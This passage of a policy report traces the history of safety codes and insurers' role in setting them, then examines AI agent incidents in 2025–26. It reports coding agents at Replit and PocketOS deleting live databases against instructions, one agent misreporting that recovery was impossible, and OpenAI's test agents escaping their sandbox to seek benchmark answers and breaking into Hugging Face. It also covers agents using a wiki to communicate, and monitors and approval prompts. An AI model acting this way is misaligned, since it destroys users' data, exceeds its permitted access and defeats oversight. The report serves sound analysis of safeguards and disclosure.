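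Tracing the cause of explosions mattered more for the content of the rules. The steamboat act of 1838 passed while engineers and politicians still disagreed about why boilers exploded, and it had no measurable effect. The act of 1852 did reduce explosions, even though members of Congress had been arguing about the causes only a few years earlier. Its yearly pressure test could find many weak boilers, whatever had weakened them. The test missed cracks like the one in the Grover boiler, but once engineers understood these cracks, rule-makers could penalise the design that produced them.

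### What spread them

Boiler and electrical manufacturers wanted uniform rules so that they could sell one design across the country. A reviewer of *Engineering Rules*, Yates and Murphy's history of standard-setting, was struck by how many successful standards concerned performance or interoperability (whether products work together), writing in the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, Notice & Comment. Producers and the organisations that buy from them both gain from such standards. A safety rule may instead protect people who buy nothing from the company that has to pay to comply, such as a neighbour or a child.

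The boiler and wiring codes spread partly because they gave manufacturers a single market as well as safer products. The proposed saw rule offered most manufacturers no such benefit and could have made them dependent on a competitor's patents.

A forum made this kind of agreement possible. ASME's committee and the 1896 electrical conference each settled on one text that manufacturers, insurers and officials could all use. The 1852 steamboat act succeeded without a comparable forum because Congress could write one rule for every passenger steamboat in the country, while no single authority could do that for factory boilers or wiring.

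Insurers and buyers have most influence when the people they deal with cannot do without them. Mortgage lenders generally require home insurance, and Massachusetts made car insurance compulsory in 1927, as every other state except New Hampshire eventually did. Companies can do without cyber insurance, so cyber insurers have less influence. A binding standard can also spread without insurers if a regulator can ban products that fail it, as happened with cribs.

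According to CSIS, insurers also spread building codes by grading how rigorously each community enforces its code and setting prices accordingly, which gives local governments a reason to adopt the code and hire inspectors. Careless electricians hid bad work from both insurers and city inspectors, so CSIS overstates the case when it says that fire codes are enforced mainly because owners cannot otherwise get insurance.

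Official adoption was decisive for boiler standards, but standards have also spread by contract. UL's label relied at first on insurers, and the card networks reached nearly every shop through its bank. Insurers and card networks had leverage over businesses that an ordinary trade association lacks.

### What made them effective

The four histories contain no good evidence that a rule reduced accidents when nobody outside the regulated business could check compliance. There is good evidence that the pressure tests of 1852 reduced accidents, but not that the unguided inspections of 1838 or the self-assessments under the card standard did.

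The person who checks also needs a reason to be honest. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, compares safety certifiers with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies issuing securities chose which agency rated them, so the agencies competed to be lenient. UL has also depended on manufacturers' fees since 1917, but Weil thinks this arrangement works because a product's buyers are usually the people it might hurt, so they want a mark they can trust.

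Weil concludes that good verification requires someone who bears the risk, though that alone is not enough. Steamboat inspection after 1852 may be an exception. The inspectors did not bear the losses from explosions, but they were paid by the government instead of by the owners, and explosions fell.

Boilers and cribs changed slowly, which helped their codes because a sound rule stayed sound for years. Electrical equipment changed much faster, but a new appliance does not alter how a copper wire heats up, so committees could add rules for new devices while most of the old rules remained valid. With AI agents, attackers can make an existing precaution less effective, and a three-year revision cycle would be too slow to deal with that.

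A good test and a suitable hazard did not guarantee a rule. The Commission had a precise test for table saws but lacked the industry's agreement. A rule about a product also doesn't control what buyers do with it after the sale. Woodworkers, for example, took the guards off their saws.

### Can insurers regulate safety?

In *Outsourcing regulation* (2012), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that private insurers can sometimes set and enforce safety standards better than governments. Unlike a government agency, an insurer has to pay when it misjudges a risk.

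Insurers also have two reasons to prevent accidents. An insurer that requires a cheap precaution can lower its price and win customers. Once a customer has paid the premium, any accident the insurer prevents saves it money.

Ben-Shahar and Logue set out the methods in a shorter article for the Cato Institute. An insurer can offer a discount for a precaution and let each customer decide whether it is worth the cost, whereas a government typically requires the same precaution of everyone. Insurers also turn the courts' vague demand for "due care" into specific instructions.

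Insurers can encourage precautions that mostly benefit other people. A hidden tracking device deters thieves from stealing any car, because they cannot tell which cars have one. An individual owner has little reason to pay for that wider benefit, but an insurer that covers many of those cars has reason to, and insurers have often given discounts of 20 per cent for such devices.

Ben-Shahar and Logue accept that insurers are not always the better regulators and that their interests can differ from society's. CSIS also raises a concern about accountability, because nobody elects insurers and they need not consider any public interest beyond their own losses.

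#### The case that insurers mostly limit their own damage

In *Liability Insurance and Accident Prevention* (2005), the insurance scholar Kenneth Abraham examined how the idea that liability insurance prevents accidents had evolved. In 2022, he and Daniel Schwarcz argued that enthusiasts had taken the idea too far. They describe most of what insurers do about risk as damage control, which only restores some of the care lost to moral hazard. In their view, insurance prevents losses only if there are fewer than there would have been without any insurance, and insurers face serious obstacles to achieving that.

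An invented example shows why both sides can be right. Suppose a company with $5 million in assets has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing an accident that would cost its neighbours $50 million. A precaution costing $100,000 a year would halve that chance.

- **Without insurance.** The precaution would save the neighbours an expected $250,000 a year. The company can lose only its $5 million, so it would save an expected $25,000 and has no financial reason to act.
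- **With insurance that reflects the precaution.** If the company must insure the full loss and the insurer prices it exactly, the premium falls by $250,000. The precaution now pays for itself.
- **With insurance that ignores the precaution.** If the insurer cannot tell whether the company has taken the precaution, the premium stays the same. The company saves nothing by being careful, and its incentive is even weaker than it was without insurance.

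Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it could not pay for the harm it might cause. Trout thinks insurers can do a lot of good in such cases, but notes that the law would usually have to make insurance compulsory. A company has little reason to buy cover for damages it would never have to pay.

The dispute therefore depends largely on whether insurers can see what their customers do. Ben-Shahar and Logue expect competition to favor insurers that find effective precautions, but in cyber insurance it favored those with easier questionnaires.

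#### What the studies found

Trout collects studies that support both sides. Insurance against frequent, minor pollution appears to have made policyholders less careful in some cases and only slightly more careful in others. Insurance appears to have reduced the harm from rarer, more expensive accidents, such as oil spills and leaks from waste storage tanks. Insurers have more reason to inspect when one claim could cost them a lot, which also helps explain why Hartford Steam Boiler sent inspectors to factories.

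Research on car insurance is similarly divided. Cohen and Dehejia found strong evidence that insurance made drivers take more risks. Jin and Vasserman studied drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and they became another 30 per cent safer once monitored.

Liability insurers can also save money by helping customers win lawsuits instead of preventing harm. Trout cites research finding that insurers covering employers against employees' discrimination claims mainly coached them to avoid being sued and did less to improve the workplace.

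Overall, this evidence favors Abraham and Schwarcz on ordinary insurance, where an insurer has little reason to look closely at any one customer. Ben-Shahar and Logue have a stronger case where losses are large and the insurer can observe whether the customer takes precautions.

#### Insurers acting together

Insurers' most lasting contributions came from institutions they funded jointly. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) names the National Board of Fire Underwriters, UL and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety among the bodies through which insurers have protected both the public and their own profits. Joint funding spreads the cost of safety research that rivals could use for free if one insurer paid for it alone.

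Avraham and Porat (2023), in *The Dark Side of Insurance*, argue that insurers as a group have the opposite interest. Each insurer wants its own customers to be safer this year, but the industry would shrink if risk disappeared. The fire laboratories and crash tests are evidence against the strongest version of this theory, because insurers acted as a group to reduce risk. Their shared interest may still limit how much risk they try to remove.

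#### Two tests from the history of standards

In *Setting Safety Standards*, Cheit (1990) compared public and private standard-setting through four paired case studies, including ones on grain elevators and woodstoves. Cheit challenged the old saying that governments make safety standards too strict and private bodies make them too lenient, and found advantages in each arrangement.

The histories of boilers and appliances support that challenge. Congress passed an ineffective boiler law in 1838, while UL, a private laboratory, rejected about half the products it tested in 1916. Table saws fit the old saying better, because UL's committee twice declined to require the protection that the Commission later proposed. Who wrote a rule is therefore a poor guide to how strict it will be.

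*The Disaster Experts* (Knowles, 2011) is a history of the insurance inspectors, engineers and officials who became America's authorities on risk. Their influence grew over more than a century, yet Knowles judged them only slightly closer to protecting the public from disasters than they had been a decade earlier. The existence of a code, or of a profession that writes codes, is therefore not proof of safety. Knowles's judgment is a reason to be somewhat less enthusiastic about insurers, but equally a reason to doubt that public officials would have done better with the same expertise.

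### Anaesthesia and crash tests

Two shorter cases show how insurers' records and money can improve safety without a code that binds everyone.

In the mid-1980s the American Society of Anesthesiologists began collecting files from many insurers on what had gone wrong in closed malpractice cases, in what became the Closed Claims Project. Any one hospital saw few serious anaesthetic accidents, but reviewers could look for patterns in the pooled files. Many of the worst cases involved patients who were not getting enough oxygen, a problem that better monitoring could reveal in time.

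Trout and colleagues credit the project with producing best practices that helped sharply reduce deaths, while insurance became more widely available. How much the project itself contributed is uncertain, because operating theatres were also adopting new monitoring equipment in those years. Its files cover only injuries that led to claims and don't record how many anaesthetics were given, so they can reveal causes but can't be used to calculate a death rate.

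Cyber insurers also have claims files, but these often leave out which precautions the victim had taken. An anaesthetist normally keeps a record during the operation, before anybody knows there will be a lawsuit. Lawyers also have much less reason to suppress a file's contents once the case has closed.

Car insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959 and fund it entirely. It crash-tests new cars and publishes safety ratings, which, according to Ben-Shahar and Logue, help buyers choose safer cars and push manufacturers to improve their designs. Weil thinks the ratings stay trustworthy because insurers pay for the crashes and want accurate results. Manufacturers can legally ignore the ratings, but customers can still use them to compare rival cars.

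American road deaths per mile fell by 90 per cent over the twentieth century. In Trout's account, insurers contributed to that fall by funding the ratings and lobbying for compulsory airbags. Measuring deaths per mile accounts for the large increase in driving over the century. But the fall cannot show how many lives the crash tests saved, because more than half the century had passed before the institute existed, and roads, seat belts and medical care improved as well.

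### The trouble with learning from successes

People remember boilers and electrical wiring because their codes succeeded. Even if every famous code followed a public disaster, that wouldn't show that disasters produce codes, because it leaves out the disasters that didn't lead to one. Window cords and table saws injured people for decades without leading to the rules that consumer groups wanted.

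The four histories contain about ten attempts to make a rule, including the two steamboat acts, the arc-fault requirement and the card standard. Seven conditions, each met or unmet, can combine in 128 ways. Ten attempts are too few to establish which combination is necessary, especially when the successful ones tend to share several conditions.

The conditions also look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. In 1905, investigators of boiler explosions still usually suspected causes other than lap-seam cracks, which seem an obvious cause now. Someone filling in the table then might have written that nobody could trace the real cause.

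It may be too early to count cyber insurance as a failure. The national boiler code came out 49 years after Hartford Steam Boiler opened in 1866. Cyber insurance dates only from the late 1990s, so in 2026 it is about as old as boiler insurance was in 1895, when explosions were still common and there was no national code. But CSIS says the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify its customers' security, which suggests that more time alone will not solve the problem.

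While the old codes were spreading, engineers were organising as a profession and states were hiring inspectors who could enforce technical rules. In the 1910s, as states began to adopt ASME's boiler code, new workers' compensation laws also made employers pay for injuries at work. Trout reports that injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, and credits insurers' inspectors and safety engineers. A factory owner in those years might have replaced an old boiler because of the code, the insurer, the new liability or the price of electricity.

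Cheit's paired studies give a more reliable answer than a list of famous successes because they compare similar cases with different outcomes. Stock and custom window blinds are close to such a pair. The rule for stock blinds, which manufacturers had already accepted, survived, while the rule for custom blinds, which they opposed, did not. This suggests that a forum where competitors agree first is important. But custom blinds were also harder to redesign, which may explain both the manufacturers' opposition and the Commission's mistakes about costs and deadlines.

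## Coding agents that deleted company data, and what practitioners changed

Coding agents write software and can also run commands on the systems that host it. In July 2025, one deleted a live database on the development platform Replit, and in April 2026, another deleted the database of PocketOS, a small software company. Each time, the company hosting the data began changing its product within days, without waiting for a formal rule.

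### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of the business software community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app by giving Replit's agent instructions in plain language. He had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent should change nothing, and according to SaaStr he warned it eleven times in capital letters. When some database queries came back empty, the agent ran destructive commands despite the freeze, erasing 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

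The model erred by running those commands against instructions, but Replit's design made the consequences serious. Apps on the platform used the same database for testing and live data, which Lemkin had not realised. The freeze was only a request in the conversation, and Replit had no setting that could enforce it.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that he could not roll back the change, but he recovered the data. The Stack, a technology news site, noted that Replit's quick-start guide already described the rollback feature and that Lemkin had not published his exact prompts. It also doubted that a hastily built trial project should be called "production". But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in a post reprinted by SFist (2025) and said it "should never be possible".

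Masad's staff started separating test and live databases that weekend. He also promised a planning mode, in which users can discuss changes with the agent without risking their code. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify a live database and can read only a copy of it. Changes to the live database's structure take effect when the user publishes the app and approves them. If someone deletes the whole database, Replit can restore it within seven days.

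The change was slow to reach every app. Some apps that users had copied still shared a database with the original until Replit shut those databases down on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after the incident. SaaStr also doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and payments. On Friday 24 April 2026 a Cursor agent was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a test copy of its systems. Cursor is a coding tool, and this agent ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The founder described what happened next (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*):

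1. The agent ran into a mismatch between credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
2. It looked for a token that would let it do so and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains.
3. It sent a single deletion command to Railway's API, the interface that programs use. Railway carried out the command without asking for confirmation.
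4. The volume held live customer data, and the backups disappeared along with it. The deletion took nine seconds.

Some later accounts get the credential wrong. For example, Smith (2026) writes in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* that the agent found a key for AWS, Amazon's cloud service, but Crane and Railway both describe a Railway token.

Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and both Cursor's built-in instructions and PocketOS's own project rules prohibited destructive commands. The agent assumed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and it used a credential meant for another job.

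The command that reached Railway is a more reliable record than the agent's own explanation, which Crane treats as a confession. A model writes such an explanation after the event and may get it wrong, as Replit's agent did about rollback.

**Permissions.** The token gave access to everything in the account. Crane complained that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning it could do anything. Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers could already create tokens limited to one project or environment, but he conceded that the process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious.

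Railway's dashboard kept a deleted volume for 48 hours in case the customer changed their mind, but its API deleted the volume immediately. A Railway employee explained this difference in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* to a customer who had lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion.

Railway stored a volume's backups in the same volume, and the newest other copy PocketOS could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping them rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

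Railway, which keeps separate disaster backups at another site, later recovered all the data. But after 30 hours, Crane was still waiting to hear whether recovery was possible. Accounts based only on his first post therefore overstate the permanent loss, though the incident did disrupt his customers.

Railway now holds volumes deleted through the API for 48 hours too, and delays the deletion of backups. In its changelog of 1 May, Railway (2026) attributes the new delay to the incident. The delay was still in force in August, when a customer asked for help removing an unwanted volume and Railway's support bot replied in the thread *Detached volume cannot be deleted* that nobody could shorten the wait.

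Abdelwahab also recommended Railway's built-in agent, which he said submits every destructive operation for the user's review. But in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a customer, johanstivenrengifo, reported asking that agent to analyse a connection error and finding that it had deleted the database and its volume. The customer did not say whether the agent had requested approval.

### The precautions that practitioners recommend

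Crane ended his post with five minimum demands, and SaaStr and Railway published advice of their own. Most of it comes down to six precautions:

- **Separate test and live systems.** This would have protected Lemkin's data. It did not protect PocketOS, which already had a staging environment, because the agent found a token that also worked on the live one.
- **Narrow, short-lived credentials.** A token that could only manage domains could not have deleted a volume. Railway's project tokens limit where an agent can act, but a token for the live project might still allow deletions there. Abdelwahab therefore also suggests connecting agents through a service that issues short-lived tokens and offers only a fixed set of tools.
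- **Approval for irreversible actions.** Crane wants a confirmation that the agent cannot complete by itself, such as one sent by text message or email. If the API merely asked "are you sure?", an agent could answer yes.
- **Delayed deletion.** This works even when the agent has full access and nobody is watching, provided that somebody notices in time. It is no help if an agent leaks data or pays the wrong person.
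- **Backups beyond the agent's reach.** The PocketOS backups failed this test, whereas Railway's offsite copies passed it.
- **Action logs.** SaaStr asks for a record of every action an agent takes. Neither incident led directly to a new logging default, although both showed that an agent's own account is a poor substitute for a log.

In March 2026, a month before an agent found Crane's token and deleted PocketOS's data, Anthropic described similar behaviour by its own engineers' agents in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. One agent met a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens. Another tried to restructure a live database.

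### Norms or only advice?

Several of these precautions are older than AI agents. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions, and Crane called the lack of narrowly scoped tokens an oversight from 2015. Railway had designed its API for scripts and assumed that whoever wrote a script knew what it would delete, which became an unsafe assumption with agents.

Separating test data from live data comes closest to being a norm. PocketOS already did it, The Stack criticised Lemkin for working without it, and Replit has now made it the default. A default also protects people who never hear about the incident, but only on that company's platform.

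Using narrow credentials is still closer to advice than to a norm. In sungkhum's Railway forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one customer had added a separate backup after reading Crane's post. Another said people would be fine if they didn't leave a live key in a random file "like this guy did". Such disapproval can enforce a norm, but it was aimed at the key owner's carelessness, and someone else in the thread was still asking for narrower keys.

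Evidence about which safeguards people actually use mostly concerns approvals, and it shows that many people opt out of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25 per cent of interactive sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, started with permission checks switched off. Much less is known about how many deployers use access tokens with narrow permissions or keep backups where an agent can't reach them.

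#### Later deletions

Agents went on deleting data in 2026:

- In July, Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's live database for a test one, and backups saved only part of the data (Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*).
- In September, Claude Code reportedly deleted about 48,000 files in 103 seconds, although the user had told it to change only a test copy. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* traces the error to a Windows feature that makes one folder appear inside another. The test copy was therefore not fully separate from the real project.
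- In November, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. He got them back from Dropbox's version history, which Claude could not reach, according to Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*.

A case from October probably does not belong on this list. The Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that an AI agent had deleted the edited second season of a reality show from a production company's server. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) repeated the claim outside Sweden. Within days the broadcaster, TV4, said its investigation had found human error and a failed backup, with no AI involved (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). TV4 was investigating a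 mishap on its own show, but its named programme director is a better source than Aftonbladet's anonymous ones.

The repeated incidents show that the precautions are not yet universal. But people were also using agents more, so the repeats do not show that practitioners are ignoring the precautions. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) list 92 failures that no attacker triggered, but they warn that their records cannot be used to calculate failure rates or determine which controls work.

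### Do people read approval prompts?

Many practitioners doubt that approval prompts protect anyone, because users learn to click "approve" without reading. The newsletter Resilient Cyber calls this human check an illusion. Anthropic's figures give this view some support. Its March article reported that Claude Code users approved 93 per cent of permission prompts, and its August article put the figure at 97 per cent. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most requests are probably harmless.

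Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. About 17 per cent refused early in a session, but only about 5 per cent did after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people protecting their own data might refuse more often. But the decline within sessions is consistent with repeated prompts wearing down attention.

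Approval prompts can also be too unclear for users to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, a prompt had appeared but did not make the consequences clear. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

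Smaller studies have found similar results. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of the 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" simply to get rid of prompts, and only three read prompts carefully.

#### Replacing the reviewer with a classifier

Anthropic uses a second model, a classifier, to review most of the agent's actions in Claude Code's "auto mode". Harmless actions, such as reading files, go ahead immediately. The classifier checks riskier ones against the user's messages and a list of rules. It does not see the agent's own explanations, so they cannot influence its decision. If it blocks an action, the agent has to find another way, and after three blocks in a row the system asks a person.

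In the experiment, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 per cent. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved and missed only six that the testers stopped. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, because customers get more done when the agent rarely asks for approval.

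The classifier did somewhat worse on real mistakes, missing 17 per cent of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, according to Anthropic's March article. That is about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be between 10 and 30 per cent. In most of the misses, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic concedes that auto mode may be less safe for somebody who already reads every request carefully.

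#### Asking less often, or asking better questions

Researchers and tool makers have proposed several other remedies, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the main ones. A sandbox confines the agent to an isolated environment where it can act freely, but this is safe only if somebody has set the boundaries correctly. In the September deletion of 48,000 files, the boundary looked sound but had a gap.

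Another option is to ask the user to approve a whole plan instead of each step. People seem to take plans more seriously. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of individual requests, though this may partly be because they reject plans for reasons of taste as well as safety. In the PocketOS case, the agent improvised the deletion, so plan approval would not have stopped it unless the software held the agent to its plan. Crane cites a December 2025 case in which a Cursor team member acknowledged a critical bug in how Cursor's planning mode enforced such limits.

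*Options, Not Clicks* proposes an option between "allow once" and "always allow". The user approves a limited range of actions and can add fixed rules, such as never sending a particular tax form to anyone. The software asks again only when the agent goes outside that range.

Experienced users may already be moving from approving each step to watching the agent work and stepping in when needed. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users switched on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. This kind of supervision can catch an agent that gradually goes wrong, but it is little use against a deletion that takes nine seconds.

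Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. If requests for this review are rare, reviewers may well pay more attention to them than to routine prompts. But someone first has to recognise that the stakes are high, and PocketOS's agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when it deleted the live database.

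## The 2026 attack on Hugging Face, and how agent incidents are disclosed and counted

The deletions at Replit and PocketOS mainly harmed the people using the agents and their customers. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company, Hugging Face, whose platform developers use to share AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to, and for several days neither company knew whose agents they were.

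### Who found the attack, and when

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software, and it had switched off some of their usual safeguards. The test environment was supposed to have no internet access, but the agents got out and looked for the test's answers, some of which they suspected were stored at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents ran on an internal research model that the company never meant to release.

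Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its own monitoring, shut it down and published a notice on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no tampering with its public models and datasets. The company had told the police and could not identify which model was responsible. Its investigators had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions. They first tried commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the work, so the investigators used an open-weight model on their own machines.

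On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected, according to Fortune (2026). An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI staff to the agents, and the next day they linked the agents to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) announced this in its first public statement, on 21 July, and wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The alert was internal, but it came three days after Hugging Face's notice.

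OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents through a shared internal system and reaching the internet without permission. In early July the agents overloaded that system and caused an outage. The security staff who repaired it did not know what the first team had seen, and the tests resumed.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's August report puts part of the blame on impossible tasks. Before the attack, none of its models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from those 198. The company is now training models to stop or ask for help when a task seems broken. It also made changes that don't depend on the model's judgment:

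- It is isolating test environments more strictly, from the internet and from its other systems.
- It requires automated monitoring of models' written reasoning in all training and testing that involves tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This monitoring already existed but was not running on the test that led to the attack.
- For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.
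- It is writing clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it.

OpenAI also paused some training, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. But it had improved that monitoring using what it learned from this attack, so the estimate is weaker evidence of how well the monitoring would catch a different attack.

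Outsiders had limited means of checking this account. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices by two staff of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI set the terms, and Fortune (2026) reports that the review covered roughly the week of the breach and left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Casar, a member of the House of Representatives, later listed questions that OpenAI had not answered, including how many times in the past year an internal model had acted outside its authorised limits and how many of those cases the company had disclosed to anyone.

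### The September disclosures

In early September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that AI agents had left about 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki, using it as a message board. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) notes that the site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI confirmed the next day that the agents were its own. Its leaders had known for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The company had treated the Hugging Face attack as a security incident because it affected another firm, but it saw the wiki activity as a research finding. Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive that the agents' campaign was larger than the company had disclosed.

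On 16 September OpenAI published a procedure for reporting such behaviour, which lets any employee flag a case. OpenAI promises to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve, but complex cases involving other companies can take longer. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company released six cases that day, the earliest from the previous October. In one, agents uploaded a workbook to public file-hosting sites despite instructions to use only local files. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, said the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no explicit disclosure standards. But OpenAI had signed an EU code that sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents.

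Nine days later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used two Securities and Exchange Commission websites and Census Bureau data in unexpected ways. It found that they had read only public information. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that Transluce, a non-profit research lab, had alerted OpenAI to details of this activity.

Transluce had been searching public records that the agents left on other websites. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, traced such activity back to at least 6 March, two months before the earliest incidents then known. They also found three attempts to hack providers of public data, including an Australian government website. A week later, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*,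 added two crude attempts, one on a US Department of Education site and one on Library and Archives Canada. Both failed, and the researchers found no case in these records of an agent reaching information that was not public. (Two co-authors of both reports work for AIUC, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company.)

It is less clear whose agents these were. On 25 September Transluce said the agents at the Education Department appeared to come from OpenAI. By early October, Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026) was reporting a more cautious position from Transluce, which said that the tactics matched earlier OpenAI activity but that it did "not confidently attribute" the attempts to the company. The agents had made more than 200,000 requests to the department's site on one day in June, and the department learned of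 this from Transluce in late September. A website's owner can see the requests, but usually only the company running the agent has the logs that would explain them.

Other developers' models have behaved similarly. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that agents took unsanctioned actions on the open internet during a cybersecurity exercise. Most of these actions came from an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Scientific American. A volunteer's October post, listed in Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, described models from MiniMax, xAI and the GLM family trying to get past registration and bot checks at the US Environmental Protection Agency, though none is known to have succeeded.

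### Did the shock produce shared practice?

By December 2026 the attack had changed OpenAI's practice much more than the industry's. OpenAI's deadlines apply only to OpenAI, and they help only after an employee has recognised and flagged a case. The company says it wants to develop common criteria with other developers, standards bodies and regulators.

In September the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such a channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack. But a government can share only what it knows, and in July OpenAI itself needed several days to find out that its agents were responsible.

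Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and that the text sets no deadlines. Without a deadline, a company could wait for weeks, as OpenAI did over the wiki, and still say it had kept its promise.

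It is early to judge, since Massachusetts took three years to publish boiler rules after the Grover explosion. The attack is also an awkward model for a deployment standard, because it began in a developer's laboratory with safeguards deliberately reduced. OpenAI found that its model was over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same test when it ran with ChatGPT's normal set-up and instructions. A hospital or bank that deploys an agent has little use for rules about cyber tests, but it could use the more general lesson drawn by many security experts that basic controls would have prevented many of these incidents.

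### What the Agent Incident Registry counts

Standards writers need to know which failures are common, and news reports are not a reliable way to find out. In September 2026, Kumar and colleagues published the Agent Incident Registry, which collects 487 records of events disclosed since 2022. They work for a company that sells security products for agents, so the company has an interest in what the registry includes.

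The registry includes only events that involve something specific to agents, such as tool use or delegated authority. A chatbot that merely writes something offensive doesn't qualify. Each record also needs a source that the compilers could retrieve and a word-for-word quotation that supports it, though the quotation proves only that someone made the claim, not that it is true. The compilers started with 602 candidates, merged 115 duplicates, and left out another 52 leads because they could not retrieve any support for them. One person assigned the labels and a second checked them all.

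The registry separates realised harm, where a real party suffered a consequence, from demonstrated weakness, where somebody showed that harm was possible. The Replit deletion is listed as realised harm. A method of using a crafted email to make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data is listed as a demonstrated weakness, because nobody documented a customer who had lost data that way.

| How the event came to light | Records | Records with realised harm |
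|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure of a weakness | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Researchers making a responsible disclosure typically report a weakness to the vendor before anyone exploits it, so it makes sense that only 2 of 199 involved harm. Failures without an attacker usually become public because they caused harm. An agent that a colleague stops just before it deletes a database rarely makes the news. So although 87 of the 92 public failures involved harm, it doesn't follow that 95 per cent of all such failures do.

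The same problem affects the registry's most quotable figure, that 81 of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent itself acted, or 24 per cent, involved harm. That share depends on what people choose to publish. If researchers published another 336 demonstrations of weaknesses next year without hurting anyone, it would fall to 12 per cent without any agent becoming safer. Kumar and colleagues found that leaving out the ten most frequent sources, one of which is a single researcher's website, raises the share from 24 to 40 per cent.

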